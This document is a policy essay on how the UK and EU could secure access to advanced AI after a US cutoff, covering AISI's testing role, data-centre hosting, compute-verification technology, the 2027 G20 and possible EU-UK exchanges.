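The EU has assets that others need but finds it hard to decide to use them, while the UK can decide quickly but has less to withhold. After the June shutdown began, for example, British ministers were lobbying Washington for an exemption within a weekend. The EU took almost two weeks to open talks. The British request still failed, and ministers had nothing they could threaten to withhold in response.

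If they had ordered AISI to stop testing Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have lost some free expert advice, but it could have turned to the American centre or to private testers such as METR. The UK would have lost its early warning. AISI does not meet Dylan's conditions for leverage, because it is too easy to replace and withholding its services would hurt the UK more than the United States.

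AISI's staff can also leave. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist in 2024, had gone by October 2026, when *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called him a former chief scientist. One departure proves little, though, and AISI has so far hired faster than it has lost people. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff the following year.

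Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blames the voluntary system. He says an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require a test before a model went on sale in the UK. Like the EU's law, it might lead developers to delay launches, and it would not protect the UK from an American order to withhold a model.

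#### British assets and British delays

The UK owns more than this contrast suggests. Ministers can already block exports of some Arm processor designs, and Cavanaugh and Singer think that younger firms such as the chip designers Fractile and OLIX could give the UK something to offer the United States or China in return for AI. But a chip design is difficult to use as a threat. Nvidia said in 2022 that it had a 20-year licence to Arm's technology, and a government cannot take back a design a customer already has. Refusing future designs would put pressure on Nvidia over several years, but Nvidia could develop more of its own in that time. Fractile and OLIX would first have to make something American companies could not easily buy elsewhere.

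The contrast also overstates how quickly the UK decides. One government controls the relevant powers, and it is quick to lobby or block a takeover, but it has been much slower to use those powers to build things at home. Cavanaugh and Singer report that the government admits some data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. Coleman and Lawrence say that reforms to the queue are stuck in consultation. They want a taskforce with power over several departments because those departments get in each other's way, which is a small version of the EU's problem.

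#### European testers and European speed

The EU can act quickly where its members have already given the Commission the power to act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks after it was allowed to send them.

The EU also has technical staff. The AI Office employs engineers as well as lawyers, ENISA is now testing Mythos 5, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating dangerous capabilities. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI the same year, drawing on its cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria. This work is spread across many bodies, none of which has AISI's record of testing unreleased models. But the EU could narrow that gap by hiring, whereas the UK cannot acquire an equivalent of ASML or a market of 450 million people.

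The contrast is therefore most accurate for a dispute with Washington, where each side considers what the other could withhold. It is a poor guide to who will be building data centres faster or testing models better in five years.

### Remedies for the UK

#### The AI Taskforce

Burnham has broken up the science and technology department and created a cross-government AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it, and Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs it. Coleman and Lawrence want its one mission to be winning the UK a lasting guarantee that it can use advanced AI, by the end of the current parliament in 2029 at the latest. They would give it its own budget, quick approval from ministers, permission to take risks and sometimes fail, and authority over departments that hold up AI projects.

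The government modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which bought several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. This spread the risk because the vaccines used different methods and came from companies in several countries. Buying from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google does not spread the risk in the same way, because one government can stop all three from supplying the UK. The taskforce is a better model for cutting delays within the UK.

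#### Hosting compute

Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to offer American companies good terms for hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, as Leicht proposes. They would also set a separate target for computers under British legal and operational control, large enough to keep essential public services, research and security work going if foreign models were cut off. The government would publish that target within six months, make sure public systems could switch between models, and prepare open-weight models as a fallback. The last two steps would probably cost the least.

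The essay underestimates a problem with the hosting offer. It cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, and attributes most of the gap to grid connections taking ten months longer. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, however, a year's delay reduces a centre's value by only 5.5%. At that rate, the ten months would explain about a quarter of the gap, and expensive electricity probably explains most of the rest.

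The taskforce could do more about the queue than about the price of industrial electricity, which Coleman and Lawrence accept it cannot change. It could treat data centres as nationally significant projects, which get planning decisions faster, or write its aims into the policy statement that guides the energy regulator.

#### Verification technology

Coleman and Lawrence's most original proposal concerns technology for verifying a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to slow down AI development. Each country would need to know that the other was not secretly training a larger model. They compare the technology to a speed camera. One possible method is to record how much power a data centre's chips draw and how much data passes between them, because training a large model leaves a different pattern from answering users' questions. The equipment would have to show which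 of the two was happening without exposing the model itself.

They want AISI to lead the work, and the government to buy early devices from British companies such as Amodo, in Sheffield, and let those companies test their equipment on real infrastructure. This would use skills the UK already has and give Washington and Beijing a reason to want British help.

The UK would have leverage only if both powers wanted an agreement, which it cannot bring about by itself. China also might not trust equipment from a member of Five Eyes. Publishing the designs would help, but then anyone could build the devices. Nuclear disarmament is a discouraging precedent. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed ways to confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without revealing how it was made. Their methods were respected, but no treaty has yet used them.

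Coleman and Lawrence also want AISI to expand its biology laboratory, since the United States and China both worry about AI that could help someone make a pathogen. Demand for this work does not depend on a treaty. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it. Any government deciding whether to allow such a model's release could use that finding.

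#### The 2027 G20

The UK will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham told the United Nations that he would use the presidency to pursue common international safety standards for AI. Coleman and Lawrence propose that the UK also use it to bring together the democracies that control parts of the AI supply chain, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The first aim is difficult because the G20 usually decides by consensus. President Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves, and recently presided over their signing of a voluntary accord in Washington. Any standards he would accept are therefore likely to be weak or voluntary. They might still be useful if they committed governments to accept one another's test results, because AISI would be among the bodies best able to supply those results.

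The second aim needs a setting other than the G20. The Netherlands is not a member, although the host can invite guests, and both the United States and China will attend. British diplomats could use the year's meetings to talk separately to the Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments, which would want to know what the UK itself was prepared to risk.

### What the EU and the UK could offer each other

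Each side is short of something the other has, but most of the possible exchanges come with a difficulty.

| Who offers it | What it could offer | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI's test methods and advice on hiring testers | Few, because much of AISI's software is already public |
| UK | Early warnings about new cyberattack skills | AISI may have promised developers confidentiality |
| EU | Information that developers must give the AI Office | The AI Act protects trade secrets |
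| EU | Time on large public computers | European researchers already compete for it |
| EU | The weight of its market and ASML in a joint negotiation | The Dutch and other governments would have to agree |

The most promising exchange would combine British testers with European law. The Commission may use outside experts when it evaluates a model, and it can demand access to models that AISI has to request from companies. If AISI's staff designed or helped run the evaluations, the EU would get better evidence and the UK would see models that a company might otherwise withhold.

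Developers might object, however. They show AISI their weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them. If AISI's findings could lead to a European fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, developers would have good reason to stop volunteering their models, and the UK would lose the access it already has. Washington might also object to British officials helping a regulator that it accuses of discriminating against American companies.

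A safer arrangement would be for AISI to help the AI Office design tests and train its staff, while each body used only the models it had obtained itself. AISI already publishes Inspect, its main testing software, for anyone to use. It has worked with Inria since 2024. On 30 June 2026, the day the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5, the UK and Germany published a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security.

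Computing power is another practical starting point. The UK joined EuroHPC, the body that runs the EU's supercomputers, in 2024, so British researchers can already apply for time on some of its machines. Reserving a share of that time for safety tests would cost far less than a new British supercomputer, and the EU could ask for something specific in return, such as places for its own engineers at AISI.
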